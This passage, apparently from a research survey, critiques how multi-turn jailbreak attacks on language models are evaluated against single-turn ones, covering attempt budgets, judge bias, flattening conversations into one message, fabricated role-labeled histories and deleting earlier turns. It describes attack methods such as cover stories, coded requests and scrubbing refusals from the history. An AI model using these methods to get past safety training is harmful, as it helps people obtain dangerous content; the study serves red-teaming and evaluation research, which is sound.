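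The finished set had an ASR 54.0% higher than the next-best dataset on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 34.6% higher on GPT-4.1-mini. But Song and colleagues compared it only with other multi-turn datasets, from which they removed any single-turn prompts. The gain therefore reflects how they wrote and selected the attacks. The two language models that judged the final results had also helped select the attacks, which probably increased the gain.

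Song and colleagues also report that some categories of request look safe in single-turn tests but are much more vulnerable over several turns. To attribute this difference to the additional turns, they would need to compare against single-turn attacks selected just as rigorously. The multi-turn format has little effect by itself. When the researchers only instructed one model to write multi-turn attacks, the attack success rate was 2%, and fine-tuning the same model raised it to 25%.

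The SEMA experiments are closer to a fair comparison, because every attack had one attempt per request and the same judge. Against GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA's own multi-turn attack succeeded on 79.8% of HarmBench requests and Crescendo on 47.8%. The best single-turn attack, FlipAttack, succeeded on 44.7%, ahead of four of the seven existing multi-turn attacks and level with X-Teaming. X-Teaming was at a disadvantage because it had written its messages in conversation with a different model. Even so, the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks overlap so much that the number of turns is a poor predictor of which attack will work better.

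SEMA writes every message before the conversation starts, and the judge scores only the reply to the last one. Feng and colleagues trained versions with a maximum of one, three, five, seven and ten turns. The ASR rose up to seven turns and fell at ten. The rise can't come from giving the judge more replies to score, so this is better evidence than AutoAdv's that several messages can help. However, the researchers also found that the number of tokens in the attacks followed the same pattern. They suggest that more turns and more text per turn may both help, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

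### What MT-JailBench holds fixed

The MT-JailBench study compares multi-turn attacks only with one another, but it shows how easily the test conditions can create a gap. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from interchangeable parts, or modules:

- The evaluation function scores the target's replies.
- The attack strategy sets the general plan for the conversation.
- Prompt generation writes the messages.
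- Prompt refinement rewrites a message that failed.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop.

The table compares each attack under its original budget and judge with the same attack under both stricter conditions described earlier, a limit of ten exchanges and agreement among three judges. Chain of Attack plans a series of messages that move closer in meaning to the harmful goal. The stricter judging alone caused most of the drop for Chain of Attack and foot-in-the-door, while ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget.

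| Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, strict | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

On GPT-5, Crescendo moved from last place to second and Chain of Attack lost 70 points, even though the attacks' strategies and the target stayed the same. A 50-point difference between a single-turn and a multi-turn attack therefore means little if they were tested in separate papers with different budgets and judges.

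Some judges also seem to suit particular attacks. Foot-in-the-door's own judge gave that attack more than twice the ASR that Chain of Attack's judge did, though the two judges usually gave similar results. The SEMA experiments included an even larger disagreement. When ActorAttack ran against the open model GPT-oss-20B, 91.7% of its conversations ended without a refusal, but one judge found a harmful answer to the original request in 14.1% of them and another in 3.2%. Many conversations had drifted to a harmless subject. One meant to obtain instructions for identity theft ended with a question about how a famous impostor had influenced modern security.

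Replacing Crescendo's message writer changed its ASR more than replacing its refinement or flow control did. Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models, and Crescendo did better on the other two, both Claude models. On one small Gemma model, the combination's ASR was 78.6%, compared with 48.4% for Crescendo and 46.5% for X-Teaming.

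The wording of the messages and the rules for retrying them therefore both contribute to multi-turn success, and either could also improve a single-turn attack. Zhang and colleagues also let two message writers make up to 15 complete runs. One used a new plan each time, while the other repeated Crescendo's general plan with some randomness. They eventually reached similar success rates, though the Crescendo writer did so sooner, which suggests that repeated sampling can replace much of the elaborate planning.

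### The minimum controls

A fair comparison needs the same number of attempts and tokens, the same judge and the same stopping rule. The single-turn and multi-turn attacks must have the same goals, and the same attacker should write both, because the quality of the writing matters so much.

Researchers should count attempts by the number of messages sent to the target, including retries and restarts. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for researchers to fix attempt budgets in advance. They also do not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the budget or the judge is unclear.

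Matching the number of tokens in the two kinds of attack is harder. Suppose a conversation has five user messages of 200 tokens each. Sending five 200-token messages, each in a new conversation, would match the number of tries and the amount the attacker writes, but the target would never have more than 200 tokens of user text in its context. Sending one 1,000-token message would match the amount of user text in the target's context at the end of the conversation, but would allow only one try. An experimenter needs both comparison groups and must also decide how to account for the target's replies.

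A multi-turn attack that stops when the judge accepts a reply has more chances to benefit from the judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3% of harmless replies. A single-message attack then has a 3% chance of a false success. An attack that consults the judge after each turn, for up to ten turns, has about a 26% chance if the errors are independent. A second judge that didn't guide the attack would catch some of these errors. Scoring only the last reply in both kinds of attack would remove the extra chances, but only if the attacker can't use the judge to decide when to stop.

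*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges inside the attack inflate reported scores. Its new attacker reads the replies but decides when to stop without a judge. Given one attempt at each request against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it succeeded 76.0% of the time, in an average of 3.0 turns. The best attack that relied on a judge reached 43.8% in 3.7 turns, and the best prewritten attack reached 54.8% in seven. The attackers differed in more than their stopping rules, so these figures don't measure how much judges inflate scores. But they show that an attack can do well without seeing any replies, and that a more successful one may need fewer turns.

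The test proposed earlier for human red-teamers would also work for AutoAdv. The experimenter would clear the target's history before each follow-up and tell the attacker, so that it didn't refer to the deleted messages. If the ASR stayed near 86%, the extra tries and the feedback from them would be enough to explain the gain. If it fell well below that, the history was contributing to the attack's success.

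## Experiments that put the whole conversation into one message

Putting a whole conversation into one user message is a simpler test than clearing the target's history, because it needs only a finished conversation. In the library example, the reader would ask about the inheritance, the money, the house and the murderer all at once.

If the flattened version works as well as the conversation did, an attacker who already has the text doesn't need separate turns. A lower success rate is harder to interpret. For example, the assistant would see the question about the murderer before answering the one about inheritance, which might make it more cautious. Some researchers leave the assistant's replies out of the flattened message, and others keep them as part of the user's text.

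### The same coded text, whole or in pieces

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests by replacing the words that would give them away with other words and including a key to the substitutions. They sent each attack both as a single message and in pieces, one per turn, with the coded request last. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on a total of 382 prompts and labeled the outcomes by hand.

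Splitting the attacks across several turns made little difference on average. They succeeded 21.0% of the time when sent whole and 24.1% when sent in pieces. This comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of splitting, because the attacker doesn't escalate, persuade or react to the replies.

However, the two formats often succeeded with different prompts. Of the prompts that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only when split across turns and 8.3% worked only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, by contrast, every prompt that worked when split across turns also worked as a single message, and a third of the successful prompts worked only as a single message. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that defending a model against one format doesn't guarantee protection against the other.

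Part of this disagreement is probably chance, because they ran each prompt only once per format. If every prompt worked two times out of three, whatever the format, half of the prompts that worked at least once in two tries would work only once. Two runs in the same format would then disagree as often as the two formats did on Claude 3 Opus.

On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful prompts worked only in pieces and 8.3% worked only whole. Chance alone should make the two shares about equal. But these percentages are 5/12 and 1/12, so the result may rest on as few as 12 successful prompts, five that worked only in pieces and one that worked only whole. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time. If there were 24 successful prompts, with a split of ten to two, the figure would be 4%.

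Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that random variation may have affected the size of the effect, but they think it unlikely that this explains the whole effect, since several models leaned clearly in one direction or the other. Sending every prompt several times in each format would settle the question, because the experimenter could compare the disagreement between formats with the disagreement between repeated runs of the same format.

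Some models also had trouble with the code. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the attacks sent whole and 16.7% of those sent in pieces, which may be why the pieces did worse. Across all models, the attacks that the model understood succeeded 28.7% of the time when sent whole and 36.1% when sent in pieces. The gap was much larger for attacks that also asked for a reply in code (38.6% whole, 54.1% in pieces) than for those that didn't (22.9% and 26.7%). The advantage of sending pieces may therefore have more to do with how models handle codes than with conversation in general.

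By the final request, the two formats also differed in more than their turn boundaries. In an example that Gibbs and colleagues published, Claude 3 Opus responded to almost every piece by repeating the part of the key it had received so far, so the history contained much of the key many times in the model's own replies. This attack succeeded in pieces after failing as a single message. The repetition, the model's cooperative replies or chance could each explain the difference.

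### M2S: listing the messages and leaving out the replies

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) converted each of the 537 human jailbreaks in MHJ into a single message, using a method called M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"). M2S lists the attacker's messages in their original order, leaves out the target's replies, and asks the target to answer each item in sequence. Its three versions present the list with bullets, with numbers or as program code.

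For comparison, Ha and colleagues replayed the original messages turn by turn and had each target model write its own replies. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 1, and any score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. They chose that threshold because it best matched the judgments of two human experts. They also counted how many replies scored 1. They ran the experiment once per model.

Each cell below gives the ASR, followed by the share of replies with a perfect score. The averages are calculated from the published rates.

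| Target | Original turns | Bullets | Numbers | Code | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% / 39.3% | 81.4% / 36.7% | 68.2% / 33.0% | 85.8% / 44.7% | 89.0% / 57.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% / 16.0% | 63.1% / 11.2% | 62.6% / 10.1% | 59.2% / 11.0% | 70.6% / 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% / 13.6% | 88.8% / 12.7% | 87.5% / 13.8% | 86.8% / 12.1% | 95.9% / 24.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% / 31.7% | 83.2% / 15.6% | 87.3% / 19.7% | 88.6% / 22.9% | 95.5% / 36.3% |
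| Average | 76.8% / 25.2% | 79.1% / 19.1% | 76.4% / 19.2% | 80.1% / 22.7% | 87.8% / 34.5% |

The abstract of the conference version, *M2S* (2025), highlights a gain of up to 17.5%, which is the percentage-point difference on GPT-4o between the original turns and the best of the three formats. The single-message attack had three tries and the conversation had one, so the comparison has the same flaw as AutoAdv's, but here the extra tries favor the single message. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is a best case, since an attacker may not be able to try every format.

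Averaged over the three formats and four models, flattened messages succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the original conversations. Flattening raised the success rate in six of the twelve model-format combinations and lowered it in the other six. Ha and colleagues repeated the test on two more collections, CoSafe and a set of 600 attacks from the ActorAttack team, and got similar results.

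| Conversations | Original turns | One message, average of the three formats | One message, best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ (537) | 76.8% | 78.5% | 87.8% |
| CoSafe (300) | 57.0% | 59.6% | 71.8% |
| ActorAttack team (600) | 68.4% | 74.2% | 93.9% |

This is good evidence that most of these attacks, once written, didn't need separate turns to get a harmful answer. It is weaker evidence about how complete the answers were. On MHJ, the average share of perfect scores fell from 25.2% to 20.3%, with declines in ten of the twelve combinations.

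The judge also scored different material in the two conditions. It saw only the last reply in the original conversations, while the reply to a flattened message contained answers to every turn. If the target gave the harmful answer halfway through a conversation and the last message only asked for a summary, the judge could miss that answer in the original and catch it in the flattened version, which would inflate the ASR of flattened attacks. But a single reply that has to cover five questions has less room for each, which may be why fewer replies received a perfect score.

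The length of the reply may also affect its score. In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the judge tended to give longer replies from GPT-4.1 higher scores (correlation 0.34). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because refusals are short and score zero. But it is another reason to have the judge score only the answer to the final request, in both formats.

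Leaving out the replies made the input much shorter. Flattening cut the average MHJ conversation from about 2,732 tokens to 1,096. For the ActorAttack team's conversations, the input shrank by 84%, from 5,331 tokens to 831, while the average ASR rose by almost six points. Under a simple accumulation hypothesis, the shorter input should have lowered the ASR.

M2S removes the model's earlier replies from the input, but the target may write new versions of them in its output. If it follows the instruction to answer the items in order, it will have answered the earlier questions by the time it reaches the last one, and those answers are then part of the text it continues from. The target's input also includes the last question from the start, and in these tests it usually complied anyway.

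Ha and colleagues also single out two tactics as depending on a real exchange, telling the model to continue after it has refused and inventing a moral dilemma. The first plausibly does, since a flattened message contains no refusal to continue from, but the evidence for both is thin. Of the 18 conversations that told the model to continue, only one fell from a high score to zero after flattening, while ten scored high in both formats and two rose from zero to a high score. Of the 77 that used a moral dilemma, four fell, 40 stayed high and 13 rose. The researchers' definition of an M2S score suggests that these comparisons use the best of the three flattened formats. If so, a conversation counts as falling only if all three formats failed, which would hide some losses.

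### What separate turns and replies add

In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) varied both the wording and the format of an attack. In their attack, the user pretends to be preventing a crime that someone else is planning. They sent this cover story over three turns, and also as a single message that combined the user's turns and left out the model's replies. As controls, they sent a plain harmful request once, and a request repeated over three turns with an irrelevant stock reply after each.

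The figures below are averages over the ten models they tested, calculated from the published rates.

| | Plain request | Cover story |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 4.3% | 32.0% |
| Three turns | 4.7% | 39.8% |

The cover story raised the attack success rate by about 28 points in a single message. Spreading it over three turns added about eight more, while repeating a plain request over three turns added almost nothing. The extra turns seem to have helped only when they contained something persuasive, although repeating the same request is a weak test of what extra turns can do.

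Individual models differed widely from the average. The cover story's ASR rose from 20.4% in one message to 52.4% in three turns on Llama 3 70B, and from 64.7% to 87.6% on GPT-4o. It fell on three of the ten models, most steeply on Llama 3 8B, from 36.8% to 13.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble following complex dialogues. But Mixtral 8×22B was also among the three, while the smaller Mixtral 8×7B became easier to attack, so size can't be the whole explanation.

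The merged message left out the model's replies, so the extra eight points could come from the turn boundaries or from the replies. *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested these separately, though on only 15 harmful requests and one model, Llama 2 13B. The attack asks two preliminary questions before the harmful request.

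| Format | ASR |
|---|---|
| Three separate turns | 87.6% |
| Both preliminary questions in one turn, then the request | 73.3% |
| Everything in one message, without replies | 40.0% |
| Everything in one message, with the target's replies | 87.6% |
| Everything in one message, with another model's replies | 93.3% |

When Cheng and colleagues flattened the conversation into one message and left out the replies, the ASR fell by more than half. It did not fall when they pasted the replies into the user's message. The replies did not have to come from the target model, Llama 2. Replies from Mixtral 8×7B, a less cautious model, worked slightly better, perhaps because Llama 2 sometimes refused a preliminary question. These results suggest that the content of the replies mattered a great deal, while labelling them as the assistant's made very little difference.

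With 15 requests, the difference between 73.3% and the top figures is only two or three requests. The 87.6% is slightly off, since 13 successes out of 15 would be 86.7%. The drop to 40.0%, or six successes, is harder to dismiss and contrasts with M2S, where leaving out the replies barely changed the ASR. The instruction in M2S to answer every item may partly make up for the missing replies, and Llama 2 was an unusually cautious model.

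Earlier turns also had to be related to the goal to help. When Cheng and colleagues put two random questions before the harmful request, the ASR was between 6.7% and 13.3%, depending on how they worded the request. A reworded request with no preliminary questions reached 20%.

### ContextualJailbreak's three formats

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss from flattening, even though the replies were kept. In its attacks, a language model fabricates an entire conversation, including the assistant's side, and the target receives it in a single request with the usual role labels. An automated search generates up to 100 of these conversations for each harmful request, guided by the scores of earlier attempts.

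A judge scores the target's answers from 0 to 5. A 4 means a nearly complete answer that a competent person could use with a little more research, and a 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The researchers compared three formats on 50 HarmBench requests and four open models:

- The direct format contains only the attack's final message.
- The flattened format puts the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies, into one user message.
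- The role-labeled format presents the same conversation as separate turns.

Each cell gives the share of requests with a score of at least 4, followed by the share with a 5.

| Target | Direct | Flattened | Role-labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 48% / 12% | 72% / 38% | 90% / 74% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 20% / 4% | 62% / 20% | 100% / 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44% / 6% | 94% / 22% | 100% / 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% / 14% | 66% / 36% | 100% / 92% |
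| Average | 37.5% / 9% | 73.5% / 29% | 97.5% / 90% |

When a score of 4 or more counted as success, adding the earlier text raised the average ASR by 36 points (60% of the total gain), and adding the role labels raised it by another 24 (40%). When only the maximum score counted, the text added 20 points (25%) and the labels 61 (75%). Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the attacks work because of how the conversation is organized, not because of its surface content. This fits the figures for the maximum score, but at the lower threshold the text contributed more than the labels.

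Both estimates of the text's share are probably too low. On gpt-oss 120B, the direct format had an ASR of 48%, but plain harmful requests never succeeded against this model in the study's main comparison. The direct format therefore probably uses the request as reworded by the search, and that rewording is part of the attack's text. If the baseline is the plain request's 0%, the text accounts for 72 points on this model and the labels for 18.

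Flattening may also have moved a system message into the user's message, since the conversations typically begin with one. Developers train many models to give system instructions more weight than a user's, so this move could weaken the attack even if the assistant label had no effect.

### Attacks selected for one format

The search also gives the role-labeled format an advantage, because it tried conversations only in that format and favored those that did well. At a score of 4 or more, the role-labeled results in the three-way test are identical to the search's own results after up to 100 attempts, and at the maximum score they differ by no more than six points. The role-labeled column therefore seems to show the best conversations the search found, either with their original scores or after being sent again. The flattened column shows how well those same conversations work in a different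 format.

Resending a successful conversation wouldn't remove the effect of selection. The targets ran at a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses the likeliest next token, so an unchanged conversation should get nearly the same reply. If the conversation succeeded partly because of a quirk in how the model responded to its exact wording, that quirk will still be there. Flattening could disrupt it, but so could rephrasing a sentence or two without changing the roles.

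The results for smaller search budgets suggest that selection mattered a lot. On gpt-oss 120B, the best of the first ten role-labeled attempts scored at least 4 for only 40% of the requests. The flattened winners of the longer search, each chosen from up to 100 candidates, did so for 72%.

Selection could also explain why the gap is especially wide at the maximum score of 5. The search continues until a conversation scores 5 or the attempts run out, so it selects for the result on which the labels seem to have the largest effect.

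Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also sent the successful conversations to models other than their original targets, with the role labels intact. Among the four open models, no combination of source and target exceeded 24% at the maximum score, less than the 29% that the flattened attacks averaged on their original targets. At a score of 4 or more, the twelve combinations averaged 46%, compared with 73.5% for the flattened attacks. Some models are harder to attack than others, so these figures don't measure how much of the 90% is due to selection. But they do show that keeping the role labels isn't enough to get close to 90% on a different target.

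The researchers could separate the effect of selection from that of format by running a second search, with the same budget, that tries only flattened messages. They would then convert the winners of each search into the other format. If the role labels themselves help, the flattened winners should do better as separate turns, or at least lose less than the role-labeled winners do when flattened. If both groups lose about the same amount, selection would be the better explanation.

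### Why M2S and ContextualJailbreak disagree

At its main threshold, M2S lost nothing on average from flattening, while ContextualJailbreak lost 24 points. At the maximum score, M2S lost 5 points and ContextualJailbreak lost 61. M2S discarded the replies and ContextualJailbreak kept them, which at first sight makes the disagreement more puzzling, because one would expect M2S to lose more.

The two experiments differed in who wrote the assistant's replies, though. In the M2S experiment, the targets wrote their own replies in the original conversations, and some of these were presumably refusals or warnings. Red-teamers in the MHJ study had found that a refusal could make the rest of a conversation much harder, so leaving such replies out could help the attacker as much as it hurt. In ContextualJailbreak, the attacker's model wrote the assistant's replies to suit the attack, so there were no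 unhelpful ones to remove, and flattening could only make the helpful ones less convincing.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues suggest that the role labels make the target treat those replies as its own commitments and try to stay consistent with them. This is plausible and would explain why a fabricated agreement works better under the assistant's label than in a user's message. But Cheng and colleagues' attack worked no worse when they moved the replies into the user's message, and the work on role confusion described earlier found that models rely more on style than on labels to identify a speaker. If labels have a large effect of their own, it probably depends on the model or on what the replies contain.

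Attack selection also affected the two studies differently. MHJ contains only conversations that had succeeded as separate turns, which should favor the original format. But they had succeeded against modified versions of Llama 3 8B, and Ha and colleagues tested them on other models, where that advantage was probably weaker. ContextualJailbreak selected its attacks on the same models it used to compare the formats. This difference in selection is the most likely source of much of the disagreement, especially at the maximum score.

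The studies' main thresholds for success also differ. M2S counted a score of 0.25 out of 1 as a success, so a partly useful answer could pass, whereas ContextualJailbreak required a nearly complete one. If flattening tends to make answers less detailed without causing refusals, the loss will be larger under the stricter threshold. The fall in perfect scores on MHJ fits this explanation. The difference in thresholds accounts for only part of the disagreement, because the gap between the studies is even wider when both count only maximum scores.

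Newer models may also respond differently to flattened attacks. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* tested five flattened formats, all without replies, and raised the threshold to 0.70. The average ASR was 64.4% on GPT-4.1 and 47.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, but all 500 attempts on GPT-5 and all 500 on Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. By contrast, 28 of 40 role-labeled attacks from ContextualJailbreak scored at least 4 on GPT-5, although the search that found them had never used that model.

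The role labels may not explain this difference. The M2S follow-up didn't send its conversations to GPT-5 as separate turns, so they might have failed in that format too. The 40 attacks from ContextualJailbreak had also all received the maximum score on gpt-oss 120B, the hardest of the four open models to attack. Flattening those 40 and sending them to GPT-5 would test the labels more fairly than the original three-way comparison did, because the search hadn't selected them for success on GPT-5 in either format.

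## Experiments that remove earlier turns

Flattening keeps the whole conversation but changes its format. Researchers can also keep the format and delete some of the turns. If an attack still works without its early turns, its success didn't depend on having them in the target's history.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* and suggested that the attack works because the target eventually writes enough related text to override its safety training. In one example, the target complied with the second message 99.99% of the time when it followed the first and 36.2% of the time when it was sent alone. The first message helped in this case, but one example can't show how often attacks depend on their early turns, or how many of those turns they depend on.

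### The effective horizon

Wei and colleagues measured this in a larger sample. Using the replays described earlier, with fresh replies from the target, they tried the last k messages of each attack for every k from one up to the full length. The effective horizon is the smallest k that recovers the original score:

H = min { k : s(k) ≥ v − ε }

Here v is the original attack's score, s(k) is the score from replaying only the last k messages, and ε is the largest drop in score the researchers accept. To compare attacks of different lengths, they divide H by the number of messages in the original attack. A ratio of 1 means the replay needed every message.

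In one five-turn attack by X-Teaming, the replies originally scored 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. On replay, the reply to the last message alone scored 4, and the reply to the last two messages scored 5. The effective horizon was therefore two turns, and its ratio to the attack's full length was 0.4. If the allowed loss, ε, had been one point, the horizon would have been one turn, so the measure depends on both the judge and ε.

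The main experiment used 200 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and allowed at most five turns. X-Teaming attacked Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-4o as the judge. TROJail attacked Llama 3.1 8B, with a classifier as the judge. Few of the X-Teaming attacks succeeded on the fifth turn, so Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming again on 1,500 requests and obtained 111 that did. They also applied the measure to failed attacks, cutting each one off at its best-scoring turn.

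For successful attacks of three or more turns, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6 with both methods. The last column below is the average ratio multiplied by the number of turns.

| Attacks | Turns | Average ratio | Average number of messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, successful | 2 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| TROJail, successful | 2 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| X-Teaming, successful | 5 | 0.51 | 2.6 |
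| X-Teaming, failed with a best score of 4 | 2 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| X-Teaming, failed with a best score of 4 | 5 | 0.53 | 2.7 |

A two-turn attack has a ratio of 0.5 if the last message is enough and 1 if it isn't. If p is the share of attacks for which the last message is enough, the average ratio is 0.5p + (1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.73, the average for two-turn X-Teaming attacks, gives p = 0.54, so 54% of them needed only their last message. For TROJail the share was 64%. An ordinary evaluation would still count these attacks as multi-turn successes.

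The ratio falls as attacks get longer, but the average number of messages needed rises, from about 1.5 for two-turn attacks to 2.6 for five-turn ones, so some recent history was evidently useful. The five-turn average also means that at most 61% of those attacks could have worked with the last message alone, and the share would be that high only if all the others had needed all five messages.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple accumulation hypothesis, because many attacks still reached their full score with about half of the turns removed. They are compatible with the view that one or two well-chosen earlier turns account for most of an attack's success.

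### What a short horizon can hide

The remaining messages may restate what the attacker learned in the deleted turns. Rewriting them to leave out that information would make the experiment stricter.

Chance also affects the measurement. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that decisions to refuse or comply flipped between repeated runs at an average rate of 7.8% with the randomness setting at zero and 19.4% with it at 1.0. It recommends running each prompt at least three times. Wei and colleagues seem to have replayed each length once, since they suggest repeated replays as an improvement.

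Suppose a five-turn attack succeeds 80% of the time when replayed in full and 20% of the time in any of its four shorter versions. An experimenter who tries each length once has a 59% chance of seeing at least one shorter version succeed. Over many such attacks, the average ratio would be 0.64, even though none of them works reliably without all five messages.

The same amount of chance would hardly change the average horizon of an attack that needs only its last two messages. If every version with at least two messages succeeds 80% of the time and the last message alone succeeds 20% of the time, lucky successes and unlucky failures nearly cancel, and the average stays at about two. Single replays are therefore most misleading for attacks that depend on a long history.

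The average also excludes some attacks, because the effective horizon is undefined if no version, including the full sequence, recovers the original score. Such an attack may have succeeded by luck the first time, or it may have depended on the target's particular replies. Attacks of the second kind are important evidence for the dialogue explanation, and excluding them makes the remaining attacks look less dependent on their history. Replaying every length several times, including the full sequence, and reporting the success rate at each would be more informative.

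Finally, a replay can't show whether the attacker needed the deleted turns to find the later messages. To test that, one could give two attackers the same total number of messages, but restart one's conversation every two turns and allow the other five turns per conversation. If both succeeded equally often, a short history would also be enough for finding the messages that work.

### Restarting failed attacks from a shorter history

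Wei and colleagues tested a practical use of the measure. They ran both X-Teaming and ActorBreaker against six models, using 159 requests from HarmBench. An attack that had not succeeded after five turns got up to five more. It resumed from the end of the failed conversation, from the best-scoring turn with all the history before it, or from that turn with only the shortest history that recovered its score.

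| Restart | X-Teaming, gain in ASR | X-Teaming, messages to target | ActorBreaker, gain in ASR | ActorBreaker, messages to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the failed conversation | 8.8 points | 17.1 | 14.2 points | 6.1 |
| Best turn, full history | 10.5 points | 16.6 | 14.2 points | 6.1 |
| Best turn, shortened history | 17.4 points | 16.3 | 19.2 points | 8.6 |

The shortened history worked best for all twelve combinations of attack and target. On GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, it raised X-Teaming's ASR by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for the full history. Wei and colleagues conclude that history an attack doesn't need can make the attack less effective.

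However, the method also gets extra chances to succeed. To find a short history that works, it replays several candidates and continues from a fresh conversation that scored at least as well as the old one. Some of these will score higher by luck. The total number of messages in the table includes the replays, but it doesn't show whether the extra chances explain the result, because attacks that succeed early send fewer messages and lower the average.

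We can estimate the size of this advantage by assuming that each continuation turn used as many messages with the shortened history as with the full one. Under that assumption, the replays took about 1.7 messages per request for X-Teaming and 2.8 for ActorBreaker. With the full history, X-Teaming gained about 0.6 points per message, so 1.7 more messages would account for only about one point of the seven-point difference between the shortened and full histories. ActorBreaker gained about 2.3 points per message, so 2.8 more could account for its entire five-point difference. This suggests that the extra replays explain little of the gain for X-Teaming but possibly all of it for ActorBreaker. The estimate is crude because replaying an old message isn't the same as writing a new one. A proper control would replay the full history equally often and continue from the best result.

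A shorter history could also plausibly help an attack, because the early part of a failed attack often contains refusals. The red-teamers in the MHJ study had found that a refusal could spoil the rest of a conversation. When Russinovich and colleagues carried out Crescendo by hand and a chatbot rejected a question, they usually edited the question and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the history.

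### Removing the history from STAR

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They built a role-playing attack called STAR, in which a language model gives the target a role, softens the request, and writes each message based on the target's earlier replies. When the target refuses, STAR replaces the refusal in the history with a harmless substitute.

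They then removed one component at a time, using Llama 3 8B as the target and requests from JailbreakBench, another standard test set. Removing the entire history, so that the target received unconnected messages, lowered the success rate the most, by 25.5%. Removing the retries, which left more refusals in the history, lowered it by 19.7%, and removing the role lowered it by 17.8%.

The complete attack succeeded on 94% of requests for this model and test set. If that is also the baseline here, about 70% still succeeded without any history, whether the 25.5% drop is relative or in percentage points. Removing the history eliminated a substantial minority of STAR's successes, but most survived, even though Li and colleagues conclude that the attack fundamentally relies on accumulated history. This experiment is close to the one proposed earlier for AutoAdv, in which the target's history is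 cleared before every follow-up. The removed history was also unusually helpful to the attack, because STAR had replaced the refusals in it.

In another test, Li and colleagues changed only what came before the final message. Shortening the history lowered compliance. Keeping the last two scenes of the role-play led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, and they suggest that the middle scenes are a distraction once the opening is gone.

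This finding complicates the effective horizon, because adding an earlier turn doesn't always help the attack. An attack might succeed with only its last message, fail with its last two, and succeed again with all five. Its effective horizon would be one, which doesn't reflect the failure with two.

The two studies may be compatible. Wei and colleagues took attacks that had reached a certain score and looked for any shorter version that could reach it again. Li and colleagues measured how compliance changed when they cut the history in a particular way. Average compliance can fall even if many attacks still have a short version that works. STAR also sets up a role at the beginning, so its opening turns may matter more than X-Teaming's.

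### Which turns matter

The effective horizon is measured by removing turns only from the beginning of a conversation. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) removed turns one at a time from anywhere before the final message. They replaced each turn and its reply with a note saying that a round of dialogue was missing, left the rest of the conversation unchanged, and had the target model answer the final message again.

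In successful attacks, removing a turn made the final reply safe in 47.1% of cases and left it harmful in 52.9%. He et al. call the first kind of turn critical and the second redundant. In failed attacks, removing a turn made the attack succeed in only 5.9% of cases. They call these turns safety-critical and the others neutral.

These figures don't mean that half of the turns could be dropped together. Suppose two of the library reader's questions each establish that the victim's nephew needed money. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both count as redundant, but removing both might make the attack fail. The remaining replies may also repeat what the target wrote in the missing turn.

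On the other hand, the share of critical turns may be too high. He and colleagues selected conversations that succeeded, so almost any change is more likely to weaken the attack than strengthen it. They set the target's randomness to zero, but a small change in the history can still lead to a different answer. Rewording a turn without changing its meaning would have shown how often this happens. They describe the method as an approximate measure of a turn's contribution.

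The timing of harmful messages also differed between successful and failed attacks. In successful attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, a guard model labeled 78% of first messages safe, but only 6% of fifth messages. Failed attacks often became too explicit early on or stayed too harmless near the end. Attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover from an early refusal, while attacks on gpt-oss 20B rarely did. These results fit the organization hypothesis, but they are only correlational. A test would have to move the same messages to different positions.

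He and colleagues used these measurements to train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Earlier methods had rewarded every message in a successful conversation equally. Giving more reward to the turns whose removal hurt the attack raised the average ASR from 72.4% to 77.5%, and changing the penalties for failed attacks and refusals raised it to 85.0%. The improvement suggests that the measurements contain some useful information, but it doesn't prove that they identify the causes correctly.

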